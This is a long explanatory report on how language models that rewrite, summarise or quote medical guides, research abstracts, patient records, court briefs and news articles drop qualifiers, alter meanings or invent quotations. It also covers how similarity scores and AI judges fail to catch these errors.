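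### An accurate guide that nurses misread

The process for writing the guide is meant to keep it accurate and complete, but that doesn't guarantee that nurses can use it. *User Testing to Improve Retrieval and Comprehension of Information in Guidelines* (Jones, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which 30 nurses tried to find and explain key points in two entries. The researchers interviewed ten nurses at a time and revised the text after each round. In the first round, nurses failed to find or understand a point in 36 of 340 possible cases. In the third, new nurses using the revised text failed only three times.

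Some of the guide's wording was correct but still confused nurses. Voriconazole, an antifungal drug, comes as 200 mg of powder. Adding 19 mL of liquid makes 20 mL of solution, because the powder takes up space. The guide gave the strength as "10 mg in 1 mL", but several nurses were thinking about 200 mg and 19 mL and didn't see how this figure was relevant. The researchers changed it to the equivalent "20 mL containing 200 mg" and put it next to the mixing instructions. The proportion of nurses who measured a dose correctly then rose from four in ten to eight in ten.

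Nurses had also asked for a summary of each entry, so the researchers added one after the first round. They removed it after the second, because most nurses said they wouldn't read past it and worried about missing important advice.

*User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration* (Jones, McGrogan and colleagues, 2020) then tested whether the new wording changed what nurses did. On their own wards, 273 nurses and midwives prepared a dose of voriconazole, renamed so that nobody could rely on memory, and gave it to a training arm. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either the current guide entry or the user-tested one, which presented the same information differently. Of those using the user-tested entry, 48% made no errors in the steps that depended on the guide, compared with 20% of those using the current one.

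On the study's main measure, 49% of nurses with the user-tested entry made at least one moderate or severe error in those steps, compared with 59% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The nurses had to work alone with an unfamiliar drug, so they probably made more errors than they would in normal practice.

One instruction in the current entry read, "give over 1–3 hours (maximum rate 3 mg/kg/hour)". The prescribed dose was 6 mg per kilogram, so the infusion had to last at least 6 ÷ 3 = 2 hours. Some nurses took the first number they saw and gave the dose over one hour, at twice the maximum rate. The user-tested entry replaced the range with a table and an equation, and errors in the rate fell from 40 to 13. An assistant that quoted the original instruction exactly would have repeated the misleading range, and if it had stopped before the brackets, it would also have left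 out the maximum rate, which was the only warning.

### What GPT-4 changed

User testing takes time and skills that many hospitals lack, and the UK has thousands of local guidelines. Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi therefore tested whether a language model could help (*Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, 2026). They told GPT-4, released in March 2023, to make 20 entries from the 2019 version of the guide clearer without altering their content. Three intensive-care pharmacists each independently compared 153 subsections with the originals, looking for clinically important differences.

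| Departure from the original | Flagged by at least one pharmacist | By one only | By two | By all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 30 subsections (20%) | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Addition | 7 (5%) | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Change of meaning | 18 (12%) | 16 | 2 | 0 |

Most subsections had no flagged problem, but 18 of the 20 entries had at least one. Only levetiracetam (an epilepsy drug) and paracetamol had none.

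GPT-4 changed "hypotension" to "hypertension", turning low blood pressure into high. If an entry lists the wrong one as a side effect, a nurse may watch for the opposite of the drug's real effect. It also changed "mg/mL" to "mg", turning a concentration into an amount. A 20 mL vial at 10 mg/mL contains 200 mg of the drug, but a nurse who reads only "10 mg" could think the whole vial contains 10 mg.

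GPT-4 occasionally omitted the contents of a whole subsection, such as the one on extravasation, which is when a drug leaks out of the vein into the surrounding tissue. Elsewhere it omitted a single detail, such as the information for one of several doses. It also made a possible side effect sound probable and weakened a safety warning, but it never changed a drug's name.

The researchers caused some of the omissions themselves by misinterpreting a recommendation from the earlier user testing and telling GPT-4 to remove information about the size of infusion bags. Six of the pharmacists' 12 comments about omissions in the dilution subsections concerned this information. Nurses need it. In the first round of user testing, seven out of ten couldn't work out the right bag size for a dose of voriconazole. A mistake in a prompt can damage every document that a system processes with it.

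### How much one reviewer would miss

Of the 55 problems, 36 (65%) were each flagged by only one pharmacist. Measured agreement between the pharmacists was still high, from 0.87 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because they agreed that most subsections were fine. On average, each pharmacist flagged 18 of the 30 subsections with a reported omission, but fewer than 7 of the 18 with a reported change of meaning.

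A problem that only one pharmacist flagged may be a matter of opinion, such as whether a warning sounds weaker, but "hypertension" is a factual error. The three pharmacists never all flagged a change of meaning in the same subsection, so at least one of them must have checked the subsection containing this error without recording the change. A hospital that asks one pharmacist to approve an AI rewrite should expect some errors to get through. A nurse who sees only the rewritten text is even less likely to notice them.

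### Why high similarity scores gave no warning

Jones and colleagues also compared the texts with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Scores for the 20 entries ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 out of a maximum of 1.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, developed the measure to evaluate machine translations and image captions. A language model called BERT converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. For each token in the original, software finds the token in the rewritten text with the most similar embedding. The average of these similarities is the recall, R:

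R = (1 ÷ m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where x₁ to xₘ are the original's tokens and the y's are the rewritten text's. The software then matches in the other direction, from the rewritten text to the original, to get the precision, P. The final score is 2PR ÷ (P + R). This method recognises that "consumers prefer imported cars" is close to "people like foreign cars", which a simple count of shared words would miss.

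Averaging hides a single serious error. If 299 of 300 tokens match perfectly and the other has a similarity of zero, the average is 299 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.997. In practice, the wrong word would probably score well above zero, because words like "hypotension" and "hypertension" appear in similar sentences. Omitting a word can also have little effect on the score, because the missing word can often match a similar one elsewhere in the text.

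BERTScore's developers acknowledged that it has difficulty detecting factual errors. In one of their examples, a translation replaced "the German language" with "English". People ranked it 558th out of 560 translations for similarity to the correct version, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) found that the measure was less sensitive to small errors when the two texts were otherwise alike. This is a particular problem for a light rewrite of a drug guide, where most of the wording stays the same.

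BERTScore also handles numbers poorly. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that sentences reporting revenue increases of 2% and 20% had a similarity of 0.97. BERTScore even rated 4% and 40% as more alike than 3.56% and 4%, partly because "4" and "40" share a digit.

Tests on medical text have found similar weaknesses. In *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote conclusions from medical studies, some of which the researchers had altered to report the opposite findings. BERTScore rated conclusions from the original and altered studies almost equally, and o4-mini's conclusions scored slightly higher when they were based on the altered studies. *ReEvalMed* (2025) found that a BERT-based score handled harmless rewording of medical reports well but penalised clinically significant errors too little.

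The drug guide's scores show the same problem. The pharmacists' findings were concentrated in four entries, including the one for amiodarone, a heart drug. That entry scored 0.95, higher than the 0.92 for levetiracetam, which had no reported problems.

Jones and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep the similarity above 0.9. They knew it couldn't calculate the score, but hoped the instruction would make it more careful. Three entries still scored 0.88. The researchers suggest that future systems should calculate the score with separate software and reject or redo any text that falls short. Of the four worst entries here, that check would have rejected only furosemide and accepted amiodarone, amoxicillin and propofol.

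The paper's benchmark for a good score is also doubtful. It cites Hanna and Bojar's average of 0.815 for pairs of correct human translations, but they had rescaled their scores to spread them over a wider range. Jones and colleagues don't mention rescaling theirs. Rescaling can make a large difference, and in one of the original translation tests it lowered the score for the same output from 0.87 to 0.66. Even if the scores were comparable, an edited copy should score higher than an independent second translation.

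The researchers' other suggestion, software that checks for specific content as MEDIC does for prescriptions, is more promising. A program could confirm that no subsection is empty and compare every number and unit with the original, which would catch "mg/mL" becoming "mg". A list of easily confused medical terms could catch "hypertension". A rule to catch a weakened warning would be much harder to write.

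### Small gains from GPT-4, larger ones from user testing

GPT-4's changes made the guide only slightly easier to read. On the SMOG scale, which estimates the years of education a reader needs, the average fell from 12.3 to 12.0. The guide's human writers, following similar advice, reached 11.8, which was not significantly different from GPT-4's result. Flesch-Kincaid scores did not improve significantly in either version.

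The pharmacists were more positive. In their 60 ratings of whole entries, they found GPT-4's version easier to understand 26 times and the original easier 11 times. They often praised its concise language and bullet points, but noted that it was sometimes shorter because it left information out.

For two entries, the researchers could also compare GPT-4 with user testing. GPT-4 lowered voriconazole's Flesch-Kincaid grade from 10.5 to 10.3, while user testing lowered it to 7.9. For aminophylline, which relaxes the airways, GPT-4 raised the grade from 9.7 to 9.8, while user testing lowered it to 8.3. Two entries are too few to measure the difference precisely. But user testing also shows where nurses go wrong, such as choosing one hour when an entry says "1–3 hours", and a model asked only to simplify the text doesn't have that information.

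The study can't show whether GPT-4's versions would help or harm patients, because no nurse used them to prepare a drug. It also can't show whether GPT-4 was less accurate than human editors, because the pharmacists didn't check the manual revisions for omissions and changes of meaning. People make such errors too, as with the pharmacy labels that left out warnings. A fair comparison would have to separate editing mistakes from deliberate updates, since the originals dated from 2019 and the manual revisions from 2024.

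As with the ClinicalTrials.gov statement, it is safer to settle the wording first, preferably with user testing, and have the assistant quote it. Pharmacists could not check a new rewording for each of three million visits a year. Ive and colleagues similarly have models select guideline text instead of rewriting it.

### Would a newer model do better?

In *Beyond GPT-4*, a commentary on the study, Nelson and Wright (2026) suggest that newer models would probably do better. They note that GPT-4 was already old when the results appeared and that the researchers used it for both editing and quality control. In a newer system, one model could edit and another could check the result. Nelson and Wright call for new tests with current models, but still want clinicians to oversee the work and users to test it.

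They also argue that the guide was a hard test because professionals had already edited it, so models might help more with documents that hospitals write in a hurry. This is plausible, although the nurses' mistakes with voriconazole show that the professional editors had left plenty to improve. A hospital that rushes its guidelines may also struggle to find three specialists to check the AI's version.

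*Bridging the Health Literacy Gap for Patients With Oral Cancer* (Baczynska, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test of newer models. It used ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to simplify 26 NHS patient leaflets. Readability improved much more than in the GPT-4 study, with Claude lowering the average Flesch-Kincaid grade from 6.8 to 3.8. The researchers concluded from similarity scores that the models had largely retained the content. On one measure, only 10–14% of the original sentences had a close match in the new versions, which the researchers attributed to paraphrasing. They may be right, but the scores can't distinguish a good paraphrase from one that reverses a warning. Expert reviewers assessed only a separate leaflet that the team had written.

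Newer models may also make different kinds of errors. When Laban and colleagues tested repeated document editing, deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage by weaker models such as GPT-4o, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, which mostly altered content. If the same is true of drug guides, a newer model might leave out less, but a larger share of its errors would be changes of meaning, which the pharmacists agreed on least.

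A second model would be a useful but incomplete check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, planted errors in notes of medical consultations and asked AI judges to score the flawed and correct versions. Eight types of judge scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of cases when it contained added or altered information, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing, compared with 50% for guessing.

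The judges did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the two best methods still detected only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of complete notes. A drug guide should be easier to check this way because its original text is short and organised under headings. A pharmacist could list each entry's doses, fluids, rates and warnings once, and the hospital could check every new draft against that list.

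## Lost qualifiers in summaries of medical research and patient records

A summary is harder to check than a rewritten drug guide because the checker must first decide which omissions matter. In medicine, the important details often take only a few words, such as the type of patient in a trial or an instruction to stop taking an old drug.

### How a trial result becomes a general claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. Most summarized abstracts, but 600 covered whole medical articles. The researchers looked for three shifts that make a claim broader than its source.

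| Shift | Original abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| A specific finding becomes general | After hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, patients on aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than patients on enoxaparin | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations (Llama 3.3) |
| Past tense becomes present | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
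| Description becomes advice | The results support using the Mediterranean diet in people who already have heart disease | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for these patients (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

The newer models summarised 100 abstracts from leading medical journals. The next table shows how many of these summaries contained a broad conclusion when the abstract had none.

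| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Twenty of the abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, and Llama 3.3 broadened 71 of the other 80. The opposite error, narrowing a broad conclusion, occurred in at most 7 of 100 summaries.

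The researchers also compared the models' summaries of whole articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The expert summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The paper describes the models' summaries as nearly five times as likely as the experts' to contain them, but this is a ratio of odds, which can sound larger than the difference in percentages. With Llama 3.3, for example, the number of medical texts with a broad conclusion rose from 20 to 89 out of 100, about 4.5 times as many, while the odds rose from 20:80 to 89:11, about 32 times as high. The models still did clearly worse than these experts, who may be more careful than a university press office.

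### Asking for accuracy

The instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" made broad conclusions more common. Across the models that received it, the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and improved. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* omits this qualifier when it describes how the prompt backfired.

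Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. The instruction also doesn't mention tense, numbers or patient groups, and a model can broaden a claim without writing anything obviously false. That might explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it did harm. The researchers tried only three prompts, and an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* thought more work on prompts might have improved or clarified the results.

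The temperature setting, which controls how often the software picks a token other than the highest-scoring one, had a larger effect. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend that developers instruct models to report results in the past tense.

### When a broader claim is harmless

Grawitch points out in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that a broader phrase isn't necessarily a mistake. People read summaries to find out what a study means, and scientists go well beyond the abstract in their discussion sections. Grawitch regards the abstract as the most guarded part of a paper, so almost any interpretation of it will look like exaggeration.

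Some of the examples support this objection. A paper that supports using the Mediterranean diet comes close to recommending it, and reading that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats instead of "did not" probably wouldn't harm anyone. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are sometimes justified, but didn't judge which ones were.

But abstracts may be less cautious than Grawitch thinks. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to judge how strongly papers expressed their main result. In some fields, the result usually seemed stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. The study used one model and a few journals from one publisher. If the pattern is general, an assistant that reads only abstracts misses some of the authors' caution before it starts writing.

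The objection is weaker for a drug trial. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes, at either of two weekly doses, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in these patients. The change of tense hardly matters, but the model added "safe", which wasn't in the conclusion it was summarising. It also left out the result for body mass index, which a parent would need if they hoped the drug would help a teenager lose weight.

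Llama 3.3 did keep "type 2", the qualifier that limits who should take the drug. Suppose another model shortened the sentence for a phone screen and wrote that dulaglutide controls blood sugar in young people with diabetes. This would include children with type 1 diabetes, who need insulin to survive and whom the trial didn't study. Their parents might think the drug could replace insulin. A developer can therefore ask whether restoring a qualifier would change what the reader does. Restoring "did not" rarely would, but restoring "type 2" could prevent serious harm.

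Readers don't reliably supply the missing limits. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees to rate how widely research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". When a conclusion had no qualifier, laypeople rated it about a third of a point higher than psychologists and half a point higher than biomedical researchers did. ChatGPT-5's ratings were a quarter of a point above the laypeople's.

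When asked how best to report a typical positive result, 64% of the human participants chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the bare claim that it is effective. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare claim 52% of the time. People also rated past-tense conclusions as slightly more credible than unqualified ones, so a summary that keeps the past tense needn't be less convincing. The differences in ratings are modest, however, and the ratings don't measure how people would act on what they read.

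### Errors in notes of consultations

Errors in a summary of a patient's record can affect treatment more directly. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on transcripts of 25 primary-care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

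The doctors labelled a sentence in a note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, so the label covers both additions and changes of meaning. They labelled a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left out its content. They called either error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
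|---|---|---|
| Total | 191 (1.47% of sentences in the notes) | 1,712 (3.45% of sentences in the transcripts) |
| Major | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so common that major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The 3.45% omission rate also understates how common omissions were, because it is calculated over the whole transcript, including greetings and small talk that nobody would put in a note.

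About three in ten hallucinations were negations, which contradicted what somebody had said in the consultation. They appeared mostly in the plan, the part of the note that lists the next steps for colleagues and patients.

Changing the prompt or workflow made a large difference to omissions.

| Set-up | Major omissions in 25 notes | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Template with strong demands for accuracy | 24 | 114 |
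| Template with detailed rules on what to include | 10 | 74 |
| List of facts first, then the note | 47 | 188 |
| Fixed data format with few rules | 61 | 130 |
| Fixed data format with detailed rules | 0 | 54 |

The first prompt in the table included a statement that every decision was "life or death and must be 100% accurate". The second kept the demand for accuracy but replaced that statement with specific rules. These included recording important negative findings such as "no fever", preserving quantities, giving the dose and frequency of each drug, and always noting whether the patient had drug allergies. Major hallucinations fell from four to one. The researchers changed several things at once, so they can't say which rule helped most. But a list of things to keep gives a model more guidance than a demand for accuracy, and the person reviewing the note can check it against the same list.

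Making GPT-4 list the facts before writing the note raised the number of major hallucinations from 4 to 25. This is surprising because the AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested found more omissions when they listed the facts first, so a step that helps a model check a note may not help it write one.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best set-ups made fewer errors than human note-takers. They compared their results with an earlier study's average of one error and four omissions per human-written note, but that study used different reviewers and different counting rules. They also developed and tested their prompts on the same 25 consultations, so the best prompts may do worse on new ones.

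### True sentences that leave out the danger

A summary can be dangerous even if every sentence in it is true. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Mistral NeMo, a small open model, to write the instructions that patients take home from hospital, using the rest of each patient's discharge summary. One version was given a 21-word prompt and the other 587 words of guidance.

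In one case, the doctor had lowered the dose of a blood pressure drug, stopped two other drugs, started a new one and explained how to take two blood thinners. The version with the short prompt left out every medication change.

The version with detailed guidance did much better. Its summary read, "You were started on a new medication called metoprolol", and included the instruction to continue the blood thinners. But the doctor had prescribed metoprolol to replace atenolol, and the model left out the instruction to stop taking atenolol. Both drugs are beta blockers, which slow the heart, so taking both could dangerously lower the patient's heart rate or blood pressure.

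The sentence about metoprolol is true, but it is dangerous because patients expect a list of changes to be complete and carry on as before with any drug it doesn't mention. This patient probably has atenolol at home and no reason to think that the new tablets replace it, so leaving out the instruction to stop atenolol has much the same effect as telling the patient to keep taking it.

To find this error, someone has to check that each medication change in the record appears in the summary. Checking each sentence of the summary against the record wouldn't reveal it, because the record supports them all.

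The researchers chose this case to illustrate a safety problem, so it doesn't show how often such omissions happen. Two doctors separately rated the models' instructions for 40 patients, 20 each. They judged the short-prompt version unsafe in 34 cases, although its average similarity to doctor-written instructions was 79%. They judged the detailed version safe in 16 cases, in need of minor changes in 22 and unsafe in 2.

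### What the 2026 results add

The error rates in these 2025 studies are out of date. Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025, Asgari and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and Mistral NeMo dates from 2024. The finding that newer models overgeneralise more is also out of date, because developers have since replaced the models it compares. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on the study itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and neither model reliably broadened the claims. Grawitch calls this result anecdotal because the test covered only one article.

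*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) also reports an encouraging result. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 135 letters asking insurers to approve a treatment, and the researchers confirmed no clinical hallucinations. However, they reviewed only five letters in detail, and the models worked from structured prompts, which probably made the task easier than summarising a long record.

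Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, altered words in 300 radiology reports, such as changing "substantial" to "small", and checked whether six models' summaries for patients changed to match. Summaries by GPT-5-mini, the best of the six, still failed to reflect 21% of changes to descriptive words, 22% of changes to how certain a diagnosis was and 24% of changes to anatomical terms.

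These percentages are rough because the researchers deliberately made some of the altered reports implausible, and because another model, GPT-5, scored the summaries. GPT-5's scores agreed only moderately with those of two radiologists, about as well as the radiologists' scores agreed with each other.

Paschali and colleagues also found hallucinations in 28–30% of GPT-5-mini's summaries of the altered reports. That looks far worse than the 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues reported, but they were counting sentences. Their notes averaged 29 sentences, so if hallucinations had occurred at random, the share of notes with at least one would have been

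1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 ≈ 0.35.

Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, which would lower this figure, but the two results may still be much closer than they look. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, published hallucination rates in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that variation may arise because some researchers counted sentences and others counted whole summaries. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

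Omissions are even harder to compare. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1, on summarising the invented records of 200 patients. The best, Opus 4.6, scored 0.55 out of 1 on a measure that rewards including key findings and penalises including others, and the paper concludes that the model misses about half of the relevant findings. But seven physicians who summarised a smaller set of records averaged 0.05, probably because they wrote briefly and left most findings out on purpose. A low score therefore doesn't show that a summary is unsafe.

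In *CARE* (2026), two clinicians marked 3–4% of the items they checked from consultations as both important and missing, compared with 14–15% of the items from hospital records. The gap suggests that a good result on a short consultation may not carry over to a long hospital stay.

Doctors who use these tools report similar problems. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians wrote 147 comments on AI summaries of their patients' records. The comments were mostly positive. When physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. But one summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate", which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

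Giving models access to more documents may not make their summaries much more faithful. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, evaluated 1,800 summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found unsupported claims were the main problem for all three. Connecting the models to a database of medical research raised an automatic faithfulness score by only 0.013.

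Clearer source text may do more to protect a qualifier. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) tested how well two Claude models preserved statements of certainty when condensing a text. Explicit labels helped both models, but longer statements helped neither. The study wasn't about medication, but a hospital could reasonably try the same approach by putting "STOP: atenolol" on its own line in the record.

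Some information will still go missing, so *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) says AI tools for searching the scientific literature should report how much they removed and how easily a reader can recover it. A researcher can follow a link from a summary to the full paper, but a link is less useful to the patient with two beta blockers at home, who doesn't know that anything is missing. The assistant should copy the doctor's list of medication changes in full for that patient and summarise only the rest of the hospital stay.

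## Quotations that the source does not contain: court filings and news answers

An assistant told to copy a doctor's list may still return different text. Language models sometimes put quotation marks around words that aren't in the source. The best-documented examples come from courts, because judges look up what lawyers cite.

### Real cases, invented words

In February 2026 an insurer asked a federal court in Alabama for final judgment against several defendants. Edward May, the lawyer for two of them, argued that a default judgment (a ruling against a defendant who fails to respond) proves nothing against the other defendants. He supported this in his brief with two quotations, each credited to a real decision. Judge Harold Mooty looked for the quotations while writing his ruling and concluded that neither existed anywhere, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District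 of Alabama's *Sanctions Order Against Edward Eugene May, II* (2026).

May attributed one quotation to *Nishimatsu Construction Co. v. Houston National Bank*, a 1975 appeal decision. The quotation ended with the claim that a default judgment "does not establish facts against non-defaulting defendants". The real opinion is about the defendant who failed to respond: "The defendant, by his default, admits the plaintiff's well-pleaded allegations of fact". The false version included the phrase "well-pleaded allegations" and added the conclusion that May's clients needed. It also contained an ellipsis, which implied that it had been shortened from a longer original.

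May said he had uploaded source material to ChatGPT to get an outline, put the outline into a second AI tool to get a draft, and repeated the process until he was satisfied. He admitted he hadn't checked every quotation. It is unclear from his account whether the uploads included the two decisions.

Mooty considered a false quotation harmful even if the legal principle is correct. He wrote that judges depend on the particular decisions that lawyers cite, "not simply the broad principles of law". He reprimanded May publicly and ordered him to send the ruling to his clients, and to the judge and opposing lawyers in all his pending cases. Because May had been candid and apologetic, Mooty imposed no fine or suspension.

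Two months later, in *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026), in the same court, Mooty dealt with four more false quotations attributed to real cases. Gregory Harp, who represented an employee suing a bank, had attributed to an appeals court a sentence about "generic, non-responsive offers untethered to the employee's disability-related limitations". The sentence sounds more like a lawyer attacking an employer's offer than a court stating a rule. Harp said that AI had written none of his brief. Three days after Mooty ordered him to produce his ChatGPT history, he deleted the account and received a refund of $5.27.

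Mooty inferred that the missing history would have shown that ChatGPT generated the quotations. Harp received a public reprimand, a referral to the licensing authorities, removal from the case and a six-month suspension, according to eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions Imposed on Counsel for Deleting ChatGPT Account* (2026). Mooty treated the destruction of evidence as much more serious than the false quotations, so the suspension doesn't indicate the usual penalty for false quotations.

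### When lawyers ask AI to check the quotations

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal from September 2025, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were false (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025). The court wrote that only "a few of the cases do not exist at all" (excerpted in *AI sanctions reach CA*, 2025). Checking only that each case was real would therefore have missed most of the false quotations.

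The lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, had used ChatGPT to "enhance" his brief and then put it through Claude, Gemini and Grok. All 21 false quotations still reached the court, according to Mixon in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*. The judges said Mostafavi had missed the false authorities because he hadn't read the cases, as reported in the Daily Journal's *State court of appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI hallucinations*. They fined him $10,000. His opponents apparently hadn't noticed the false quotations either, and the court refused to award them legal fees even though it found the appeal frivolous.

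Another lawyer knew his draft contained false quotations because a law clerk had found some. He asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it. The filed brief still had seven quotations that were missing from the decisions it cited or misrepresented them, according to an AFP story, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

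These lawyers could have checked the quotations by opening each decision and searching for the words. Asking a model whether a quotation is genuine is much less reliable unless the model can compare it with the decision.

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI errors in legal documents. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and label the details. With few exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented or distorted AI output. He has more cases from the United States partly because its court records are easier to get.

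The table shows how often each label appears on the 50 newest entries in each of two May 2026 copies of Charlotin's database. The labels distinguish between invented material (most often a case that doesn't exist), false quotations, and misrepresentation of a real authority. An entry can have several labels.

| Label | Decisions of 22 April–6 May | Decisions of 19–29 May |
|---|---|---|
| Invented material | 42 | 42 |
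| Real authority misrepresented | 15 | 28 |
| False quotation | 12 | 14 |
| False quotation, with nothing invented | 5 | 5 |

About a quarter of the entries therefore involve a false quotation, and a tenth involve a false quotation but no invented case. The true share is probably higher, because anyone who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist, but a false quotation from a real case is discovered only if somebody searches the opinion for the words.

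The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. He also told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". The latest figures may rise as people report older decisions. The fall may be steeper for invented cases than for false quotations, because lawyers now have free tools that check whether a case exists.

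### Two tests of news answers

Court records can't show how often models misquote, because nobody counts the accurate filings. The BBC came closer to measuring this in a study published in February 2025. It gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them about the news, and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the subjects judged 362 answers. Nieman Lab reported that 13% of the quotations credited to BBC articles either differed from the original or didn't appear in the article.

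The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then ran a larger, BBC-led test of the same four assistants. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. Of these answers, 1,053 contained direct quotations.

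| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant problem with a quotation | Minor problem | No problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% | 71% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% | 62% |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% | 60% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% | 34% |

Overall, the quotations had a significant problem in 12% of the answers that included them and a minor problem in another 28%. The table omits the answers that the journalists were unsure about. Copilot did best, but it quoted least often, in 28% of its answers compared with 46% for Perplexity.

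The BBC's 13% is a share of quotations, while the EBU's 12% is a share of answers, each of which could contain several quotations. The EBU figure also leaves out minor problems. The two figures therefore don't show that misquotation fell between the studies.

Citing an article didn't ensure the quotation matched it. Of the 128 answers with a significant quotation problem, 87 had at least one where the assistant had cited work by the broadcaster judging the answer.

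The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome because they were judging how other companies used their journalism and calling for regulators to act. But comparing a quotation with its source leaves less room for bias than deciding whether an answer gives enough context.

The age of the results is a bigger limitation. ChatGPT was then using GPT-4o and Gemini was using 2.5 Flash, so the rates don't describe the assistants of late 2026. Even between the two studies, the share of BBC-judged answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to its *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), but no 2026 repeat seems to have appeared. Meanwhile, the share of people who use chatbots for news rose by three percentage points in a year to 10%, according to Advanced Television's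 *Trust in news hits record low* (2026).

### Where the wrong words come from

Three answers from the EBU study show how far a quotation can move from its source.

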